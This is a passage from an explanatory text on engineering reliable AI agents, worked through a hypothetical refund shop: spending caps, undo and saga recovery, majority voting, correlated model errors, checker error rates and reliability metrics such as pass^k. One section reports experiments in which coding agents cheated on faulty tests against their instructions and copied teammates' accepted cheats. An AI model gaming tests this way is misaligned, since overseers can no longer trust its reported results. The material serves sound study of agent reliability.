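The refund shop can use the same kind of delay, called delayed commitment. The harness holds each approved refund in a queue for two hours before sending it to the payment provider. The delay is useful only if a person or program checks the queue. A simple program might freeze 30 claims that arrive within an hour and share the same wording. The drawback is that every honest customer waits two hours longer.

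When a payment request gets no reply, the harness already looks up the payment's reference before trying again, but the lookup can miss a payment that is still in a queue. An idempotency key makes the retry safe even then. The harness attaches the key to the request, and the provider stores it with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result instead of paying again.

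If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the provider will treat the retry as a new refund. If it uses only the order number, the provider will ignore a legitimate second refund for another item in the same order. The shop can avoid both mistakes by building the key from the order and the item, as long as the provider still has the key stored when the retry arrives.

Tasks with several steps may need a saga, a method that *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step has a compensating step, and if the task fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For example, the harness might mark a refund as pending, book a courier to collect the kettle, pay the customer and send the email. If the provider rejects the payment, the harness cancels the courier and then removes the pending refund. The email comes last because it has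 no compensating step. If the email fails, the harness should keep retrying, since taking back a correct refund would make things worse.

The software in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) first retries a failed step if the error looks temporary, then asks the model for another way to finish it, and undoes the earlier steps only if these attempts fail. In the shop, the model's alternative would have to pass the policy gate like any other call, because the model might otherwise replace a failed card payment with an unauthorised gift voucher. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a clerk can inspect them before approving the action.

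### Caps and automatic halts

Suppose the shop starts by giving the agent half of its refund requests, about 68 an hour, under tighter limits than the full specification. The agent may pay at most $200 per refund and $5,000 in any hour. At $50 a refund, it would normally pay up to about $3,400 an hour.

The shop can lose at most the hourly cap multiplied by the time it takes to detect the fault. The table shows the loss if every payment is wrong and as large as the limits allow. In the last row, the shop also cancels any payments still in the two-hour queue when it finds the fault.

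| Limits in force | Fault found after one hour | Fault found after one day |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per refund | $13,700 | $328,800 |
| $200 per refund, $5,000 an hour | $5,000 | $120,000 |
| The same, with a two-hour delay | $0 | $110,000 |

The limit per refund does little on its own. An agent stuck in a loop could pay far more than the $13,700, which assumes that it pays each request only once. The hourly cap must apply to any 60-minute period. If the count restarted on the hour, the agent could pay $5,000 just before ten o'clock and another $5,000 just after.

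Faster detection reduces the loss much more than the delay does. Ten wrong payouts a month, the shop's target, cost it $500, so a worst-case day would cost as much as 20 years of meeting the target. An automatic halt, which Pan, Hong and Xie recommend as a "circuit breaker", can detect some faults immediately. When the agent reaches the hourly cap, the harness stops all its payments until a person has investigated the cause.

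Slower faults never trigger this halt. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong loses about $340 an hour, or $8,200 a day, and stays well below the cap. To catch these faults, the shop needs its regular audits and other triggers, such as a sudden rise in the share of claims the agent approves. The halt would also stop legitimate refunds in any hour with 50% more requests than usual, because the total would reach $5,000.

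### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

Undo can also help an agent succeed, because it can safely try again. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair failures in cloud services without a person's approval. The agents follow a rule called transactional no-regression. The software gives the service a severity score, a weighted sum of its active alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. A repair then has three steps:

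1. The repair agent records the current state and its score.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the score again. If the score is no higher, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them all.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a faulty software image, the score rises to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Judging the whole plan lets the agent make repairs that are disruptive at first, which a check on each command might block. But users still experience worse service while the score is at 22 or 30.

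The STRATUS paper proves that the score is never above its starting value between repairs. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the second assumption, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. The paper acknowledges that perfect undo remains difficult for application data and outside systems. The score also misses some kinds of damage, so a plan that exposed a password without setting off an alert would count as leaving the system no worse.

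On AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS with GPT-4o fixed nine of 13 problems, compared with six for the next best agent. STRATUS fixed only two when limited to a single attempt, and three when it retried without first undoing its failed attempts. With only 13 problems, these rates are rough, and a current model would probably need fewer retries. The extra attempts made STRATUS slower and more expensive, averaging nearly 14 minutes and $0.88 per problem, compared with under four minutes and $0.21 for the next best agent.

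STRATUS also fixed nine of 18 problems (50%) on a second benchmark, ITBench, where the reference agent fixed 9%. In eight problems, though, it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart. Restarting might not fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting.

### Measured recovery in 2026

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) tested recovery on retail customer-service tasks much like the refund agent's. Its software runs reversible actions at once, keeping a way to undo each one, and holds irreversible actions until the rest of the task is ready to become final. If the task fails first, the software discards the waiting actions and undoes the ones that ran.

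In a test of Atomix, each tool call was made to fail with a probability of 30%, far above normal. Some of these failures lost the reply after the action had worked. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, meaning without leftover changes, duplicates or failed undos. A method that replays the task from a saved checkpoint did about as well, finishing 16. The other methods, including sagas, finished at most 7%.

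The methods differed more on emails. In 500 trials in which the task failed and the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, checkpoint replay sent 200 and sagas sent 400. Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. Atomix's result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.74%. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 bad emails, so its protection depends on whoever adds a tool classifying it correctly.

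Delaying effects also helps against steps that are each permitted but harmful in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and posts the summary to Slack. The system, also called Cordon, makes local changes on a hidden copy and holds outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. It stopped all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' tests before any harm, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Undoing local changes typically took about four milliseconds. The researchers designed Cordon for this kind of workflow, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle combinations nobody has anticipated.

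Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found only one study of such practices in agent applications running in production. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored data had become corrupted, or what resources it took. The refund shop would have to measure its own recovery rate by deliberately causing faults in its staging copy.

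### Where undo fails

An undo can also go wrong. For example, the courier may already have collected the kettle when the harness tries to cancel. *Robust Agent Compensation* then returns an error, and Atomix reports the unresolved effects to an operator. The shop needs a clerk to receive these reports. It also needs a list of what has and hasn't been reversed. Without the list, a clerk may repeat a step that worked, such as sending Ana a second $40.

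Other people and programs may also act on a wrong state before anyone corrects it. If the refund agent mistakenly records a returned kettle as fit for sale, another customer may buy it within minutes. Correcting the stock record still leaves the shop with an order it can't fill. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with every other agent that has acted in the meantime. It also finds that current production software falls further short on rollback than on any other part of the proposed architecture. The shop could reduce the problem by keeping returned items off sale until someone inspects them.

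The shop cannot take back information once the agent has disclosed it. If the agent emails Ben's address and order history to Ana, the shop can apologise and ask her to delete the message, but she may already have read it. A spending cap would not limit this harm. The shop can only make such a disclosure less likely or limit how much a single email can reveal. The refund specification already restricts the agent to one order's records and to the email address on that customer's account. The shop could also have code fill in the order details, so that the model writes only the explanation.

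## Lowering the error rate with retries, votes and second models

Caps and undo limit the damage from each mistake, but the invented refund shop also needs to make fewer mistakes. Most of its wrong payouts will come from a yes-or-no question that code can't answer, which is whether the photos and the customer's story support the claim. If the model gets this wrong on 1% of requests, it will make 1,000 wrong decisions a month, compared with the shop's target of ten.

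Retrying is the simplest remedy, but it works only when something reveals the failure. If a lookup times out or the policy gate rejects a call, the harness can detect the failure and try again. A misread photo produces no error message, and if a second reading differs from the first, the harness can't determine which is right.

### A vote of three

The harness could put the question to three copies of the model and follow the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. If each copy errs with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong decision is

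3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1% this is about 0.03%, or 30 wrong decisions a month instead of 1,000.

Copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Glare on a kettle may look like a crack to all of them. Suppose a tenth of each copy's errors are common-cause errors like this. All three copies are then wrong together on 0.1% of requests. On the rest, each errs independently 0.9% of the time, so the majority is wrong about 0.024% of the time. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate if all errors were independent.

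| Method | Wrong decisions per 100,000 requests, all errors independent | The same, a tenth of errors common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 30 | 124 |
| Majority of five | 1 | 101 |
| Two copies must agree, or a clerk decides | 10 | 108 |

Adding more copies can't bring the last column below 100. If an answer costs 2 cents and a wrong decision costs $50, going from one copy to three costs $4,000 a month and saves almost $44,000. Going from three to five costs another $4,000 and saves about $1,200.

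The last row assumes that clerks are always right. Here, a disagreement is treated as a warning and the request goes to a clerk, instead of the disagreement being outvoted. Clerks receive about 1,800 requests a month, which costs $3,600, but this is often the better use of a second copy when a mistake is expensive.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model gets a certain kind of case right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over three answers is right 35% of the time, and a vote over five is right 32% of the time. Rare failures tend to cluster on particular inputs, so a model with 99% accuracy overall can still be wrong most of the time on some kinds of cases.

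### A million steps without an error

The best demonstration of voting is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that got about 0.22% of moves wrong, so on its own it would typically make a mistake within the first several hundred moves.

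MAKER first splits the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Earlier text can't interfere with the model's answer because the prompt leaves out the rest of the game's history.

The system then votes on every move. It keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

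1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At a 0.22% error rate, a system requiring a lead of two votes would have less than a 1% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of three raises that to about 99%. Each vote added to the required lead lets the system handle a task roughly 450 times as long, so the required lead grows very slowly as tasks get longer.

Finally, MAKER treats an answer as suspect if it is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format, and discards it before counting votes instead of trying to repair it. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, because they were uncommon, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

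MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues had projected a cost of about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheapest per token of the proprietary models they compared, but it would have cost about $42,000 because it got 36% of moves wrong and would have needed a lead of 29 votes.

The errors were not entirely independent. In a preliminary trial on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs, but the trial was too small to rule out some dependence. Even if a tenth of the errors had shared a common cause, only about two moves would have gone wrong in both runs. In the full run, one move took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer was still the most common. Otherwise, additional votes would have settled on the wrong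 one.

### What the puzzle has and a refund lacks

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplied a strategy known to work, so the model only had to carry it out. Every move has one right answer, and the harness can compare two answers character by character. The full state of the puzzle fits in a few lines. A short ordinary program could also solve it, as the paper acknowledges, but the aim was to study long tasks.

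Few business tasks come with a known division into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this by having models split multiplication problems themselves and vote on the split. The system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, but multiplication has exact answers, which makes votes easy to count. To count votes on refund emails, another model would have to judge whether two emails mean the same thing, and that model could be wrong too.

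A business task may also lack information that voting can't supply. If Ana's photo doesn't show the crack, more votes won't reveal it. Repeating a payment does harm, so the harness has to collect votes on proposed refunds and execute only the winner.

Voting fits parts of the refund job, because the model chooses the reason for a claim from a fixed list and answers yes or no on the photos. If the harness kept sampling the yes-or-no answer until one option led by two votes, it would need just over two samples per request on average. The number of wrong decisions would depend almost entirely on how often errors coincide. It would be about ten a month if errors were independent, which would meet the target, but 108 if a tenth of them had a common cause.

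### Why independent attempts fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the versions vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system, without discussing the work. The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases.

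Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. Some mistakes were natural ones to make. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Every shared fault the researchers had analysed affected programs from both universities.

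Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may help less than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless. They tested one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has since revived experiments with many versions of a program. A team that tries this still can't assume that the versions fail independently. According to Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, no experiment can justify that assumption at extremely low failure rates.

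Language models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

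More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A shop that buys its checker from a second company may get less independence than it expects. This measure covers how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so for those questions the shop needs to know how often both models are wrong, and has to measure that on its own cases.

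*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the effect on voting directly by putting legal questions to 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. But when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the right answer was often in a minority.

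### Errors that spread between copies

Copies can also become dependent because of how a company connects them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each contained one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated. When these agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated if it showed a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work.

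Catching a cheat did not stop later agents from cheating. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. It is unclear how many would have cheated anyway, since a third of agents cheated with an empty record when their instructions said that passing code would be accepted.

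These tasks were all programming problems with a planted fault, and models differed greatly in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. But the experiments suggest some simple precautions. Voters should not see one another's answers before they vote. A retry should start in a new conversation that includes the reason for the rejection but not the rejected attempt. Vaid found that one warning from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12.

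### A checker's two error rates

A second model can review an answer instead of voting on it, as copies of Claude did in the Bun rewrite, where a large test suite could catch errors the reviewers missed. When no such check follows the review, the reviewer's own error rates need closer measurement. These are the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers it passes, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of right answers it stops.

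A judge can rarely reject valid answers and still accept most invalid ones. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives an example from an older experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks and judged its own plans. It rejected only one of 55 valid plans, but it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Of the 92 plans it approved, 41% were invalid, compared with 45% if there had been no judge, so its approval was very weak evidence that a plan was valid.

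In the same experiment, GPT-4 produced 88 valid block plans out of 100, up from 40, when a program that checks plans exactly returned each invalid one with an explanation. The 12 remaining failures were also less dangerous, because the program had flagged them and a robot would not have carried them out.

The refund agent's residual error rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the checker's false-acceptance rate. Suppose the checker passes 10% of wrong decisions and stops 2% of right ones. Each month, it passes 100 of the 1,000 wrong decisions and sends the other 900 to a clerk, along with 1,980 of the 99,000 right ones. The shop pays $5,760 for these 2,880 reviews, more than two-thirds of them unnecessary, and still makes ten times as many errors as its target allows.

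To reach ten errors a month, the checker would have to catch 99% of them. Two checkers that each miss 10% would together catch that many if their misses were independent. If the second checker also missed half of the errors the first one missed, 50 a month would get through.

Sending rejected answers back to the model instead of to a clerk saves money but adds risk. If the model repeats all 900 of its rejected mistakes in slightly different words and the checker again passes 10%, another 90 errors get through, almost doubling the number of residual errors. The harness should therefore allow one or two retries rather than retry until the checker approves.

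The false-acceptance rate also depends on whose errors the checker reviews. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. The shop should test a checker on wrong decisions that its own agent has made.

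### Opinions and instruments

*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much a checker can gain from tools. One agent wrote models that predict how rubber, brain tissue and skin deform under load. Each model had to obey nine physical rules, such as not creating energy when the material stretches and relaxes. A second agent, the inspector, read the code and either approved it or sent it back with objections. In a third set-up, the inspector could also run numerical tests, but was told to use them only when unsure. The table gives the share of finished models that passed all the numerical tests.

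| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 90% | 47% |
| Inspector reads the code | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector may also run numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

In the main result, the share of Opus's models that were invalid fell from 10% to 5% when an inspector was added. This is weak evidence that the inspector helped. Each percentage comes from about 120 models, so chance could explain the difference. Also, when the Opus inspector worked without tools, 97% of the models it rejected were valid. It caught almost no real violations, so its rejections can explain little of the improvement.

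Kimi's rise from 60% to 83% is too large to be due to chance. The numerical tests showed the inspector how the model actually behaved at many sampled deformations, which reading the code did not. This comparison favours tools somewhat, because the researchers used the same tests to decide which models were valid. The tests also check only a finite sample, so they can prove that a model breaks a rule but not that it obeys one.

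The tools were less useful because they were optional. Opus usually ran only one or two tests, and it let some invalid models through because it was wrongly confident and didn't test the rule they broke. Kimi tended to run either every test or none. A harness can run every test on every model, so that testing doesn't depend on the inspector's confidence.

New information helps more than another opinion on the same information. Pan, Hong and Xie cite a theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) that, without new outside signals, a chain of agents can do worse than a single ideal decision-maker with the same information. Real models are not ideal, so a second reading can still catch an error. But a second model that looks at Ana's photo has the same evidence as the first, whereas a program adds evidence if it finds the same photo in another customer's claim from last month.

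### Which check to use

For each decision, the shop should use the first of these options that is available:

1. **An exact test.** If a program can settle the question from reliable records, the harness should run it every time. The refund amount and the delivery date need no second model.
2. **A checker with tools.** If the question needs judgment but tools can supply evidence, the harness should run all of them and give the checker the results. For a damage claim, these could include the courier's delivery photo and a search for reused images.
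3. **A different model.** If only opinion is available, the shop should choose the model that catches most of its agent's past mistakes, which may not be the one with the highest benchmark score. Disagreements should go to a clerk.
4. **The same model again.** This is worth paying for if the answer is short and the errors vary between runs. The shop can find out by running old cases several times in separate conversations. If the same cases fail each time, more votes will only add cost.

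If none of these methods lowers the error rate on a kind of claim to the target, the shop should remove that kind from the operating envelope and have clerks decide those claims.

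## Measuring reliability beyond task success

Suppose the hypothetical refund shop is choosing between two agents that each settle 90% of requests correctly. The steady agent fails only on orders that arrived in more than one parcel, which make up a tenth of requests, and it always fails on those. The erratic agent fails on a random tenth, so the shop can't tell from a request whether the agent will get it wrong.

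Either agent would make 10,000 mistakes a month. The shop can prevent the steady agent's mistakes with one rule, because the courier record shows how many parcels each order had. The harness uses that count to send the affected orders to clerks, who review 10,000 requests for $20,000, and the agent settles the other 90,000 alone. No rule can pick out the erratic agent's mistakes, so it can't have the same bounded autonomy, and clerks would have to review all 100,000 requests for $200,000. Voting would help the erratic agent, since its errors are independent, but a majority of three copies would still be wrong on 2.8% of requests, or 2,800 a month.

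The steady agent's advantage depends on the shop recognising the cases it fails on. If the agent always misread a certain kind of photo and nobody knew which kind, its mistakes would be as hard to catch as the other agent's, and voting wouldn't help. To tell the two agents apart, the shop has to run each test request several times and look for what the failures have in common.

### Succeeding every time

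*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With one attempt, this equals the ordinary success rate, so both refund agents score 90%. Over eight independent attempts, the erratic agent scores 0.9^8, or 43%. The steady agent still scores 90%, because it gets the same result each time it attempts a task.

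An older metric for coding, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work where a test can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. The erratic agent scores almost 100% on pass@8 and the steady one scores 90%, so the agent that the shop can't use ranks higher. The shop needs the stricter measure because a refund takes effect on the first attempt.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

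C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed 80% would give 0.64, and this shortcut is too generous on average. An estimate of pass^8 needs at least eight runs of every task.

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it changes bookings or returns goods. Software then compares the final database with the one correct result. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, and about 25% in all of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task, the second figure would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o resembled both refund agents: it nearly always solved some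 tasks, and its results varied on others.

Newer models show the same gap. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had models change games in Roblox's editor. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used software changes that experienced engineers had requested, and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) used multi-stage data analysis.

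| Test | Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* | GPT-5 | 10 | 78% | 36% |
| Turkel and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 64% | 39% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47% | 9% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36% | 15% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 42% | 35% |

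The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and the number of attempts differ, and Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for current models. In their test, the better model depends on the metric. A company with good outcome tests might prefer Opus 5.5, which solved more tasks at least once, while one whose agent acts on its first answer might prefer Astra. Astra's small gap in *DMAIC-Bench*, three tasks out of 48, suggests a strong model can be fairly consistent on some kinds of work.

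An agent can have a low pass^k because it lacks ability or because it is inconsistent. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates the two by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. Over eight attempts, the steady refund agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.48. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, also measures how often all attempts return the same verdict, right or wrong, because pass^k gives a task zero whether the agent fails every attempt or only some.

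Some agent failures recur when a task is rerun and others don't, and the mix depends on the type of mistake. *CausalDS* (2026) ran models three times on the same problems. Data-science mistakes recurred on all three runs about half the time and reasoning mistakes about a third of the time, while tool failures rarely recurred. Retries are therefore a good way to handle tool failures but a poor way to handle data-science and reasoning mistakes.

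A stable average score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 benchmark tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. The changes went in both directions, so they nearly cancelled out in each model's overall score.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The fullest attempt to measure these properties together comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, released a draft in February and a corrected version for the ICML conference. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge reliability, and drew out four dimensions:

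- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

The Princeton paper uses "reliability" more broadly than the IEEE, which defines it as a probability, so a score of 0.87 on the Princeton scale does not mean that an agent works 87% of the time. The paper argues that the classical definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because the field hasn't agreed on what counts as a failure or which tasks an agent will face. A company with a written specification and an operating envelope has settled much of that for its own agent.

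All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
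| Consistency | Resources | e^(−V), where V is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, across groups of tasks with similar confidence |
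| Predictability | Discrimination | Among all pairs of one success and one failure, the share in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with violations (0.25 low, 0.5 medium, 1 high) |

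If an agent solves a task four times in five, p is 0.8 and the outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², is 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04. Succeeding every time gives 1, but so does failing every time, because the formula measures whether the result repeats, not whether it is right. The score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the least accurate agent solves 17% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that solves half of them has 0.55.

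A mistake in the February draft's version of this formula gave every task a score of zero unless its runs all succeeded or all failed, so a task solved in four of five runs scored the same as one solved in two. Articles about the draft quote consistency scores of 30% to 75%, which aren't comparable with the corrected scores.

Calibration and discrimination are useful for different things. Suppose the refund agent is right on 99% of requests. If it reports 99% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't tell which 1,000 requests a month it got wrong. Now suppose its confidence varies, and the least confident tenth of its answers contains 90% of the mistakes. Clerks can review that tenth for $20,000, leaving 100 mistakes. If the confidence were random, the same reviews would leave about 900. A shop that wants to send only doubtful cases to clerks therefore needs discrimination,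 and needs calibration only if it wants to set the threshold by the agent's stated percentages.

The overall score is the average of three of the dimensions, consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is an average in which the two action metrics together have the same weight as outcome or resources. Robustness is the average of its three ratios. Predictability is the Brier score alone, because that score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

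### Testing 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used all 165 validation tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero where possible. Any remaining differences came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. The researchers warn that an agent running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than their results suggest.

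For the wording test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One rewritten question ended "latest census pls". The paper describes a filter for stray formatting and very short texts but no check that each rewrite kept every detail, so lost information may explain some of the failures.

For the fault test, software interfered with 20% of tool calls, most often by simulating a timeout or a server error. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. All three retries fail in about one case in ten, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

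The environment test changed the format of data, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming a field. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as refunding more than a customer had paid.

### Uneven progress

Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over the two years. The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

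All the agents had low consistency, with outcome consistency on the dashboard ranging from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if four-fifths of its tasks ended the same way in all five runs and the rest ended the same way in four of the five. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the authors suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

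Nearly all models scored close to 1 on the tests with faults and the tests with changed formats. The fault scores are weak evidence of resilience because few errors reached the agents. Scores varied more when instructions were reworded, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard, so rewording reduced agents' successes by 4% to 24%. Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, where an instruction can lead to only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slight misreading could lead an agent to run a different web search.

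Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The dashboard's discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and the most accurate agent, which solved 80% of the tasks, tied for the lowest score. Even on τ-bench, for most models, accepting only the most confident answers worked no better than accepting answers at random. τ-bench's customer service tasks are the closest of these tests to the refund shop's own work, so the shop would need some way other than the agent's confidence to pick out doubtful cases.

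Recent models broke rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The Princeton safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

which subtracts the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Consider an agent that behaves perfectly on 99 tasks in 100 and does the worst possible damage on the other. Its compliance is 0.99 and its harm score is 0, so its safety score is 0.99. Averaged with consistency, robustness and predictability, that would raise the overall score of almost any agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and advise treating any decline in it as a hard constraint.

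Even the separate safety score can be misleading. One agent on the dashboard has a safety score of 1.00 after rounding, although its compliance is 0.99. If the refund agent broke a rule on 1% of requests, it would do so 1,000 times a month. The shop should look at the number of violations in each severity class, as it did when it set its targets.

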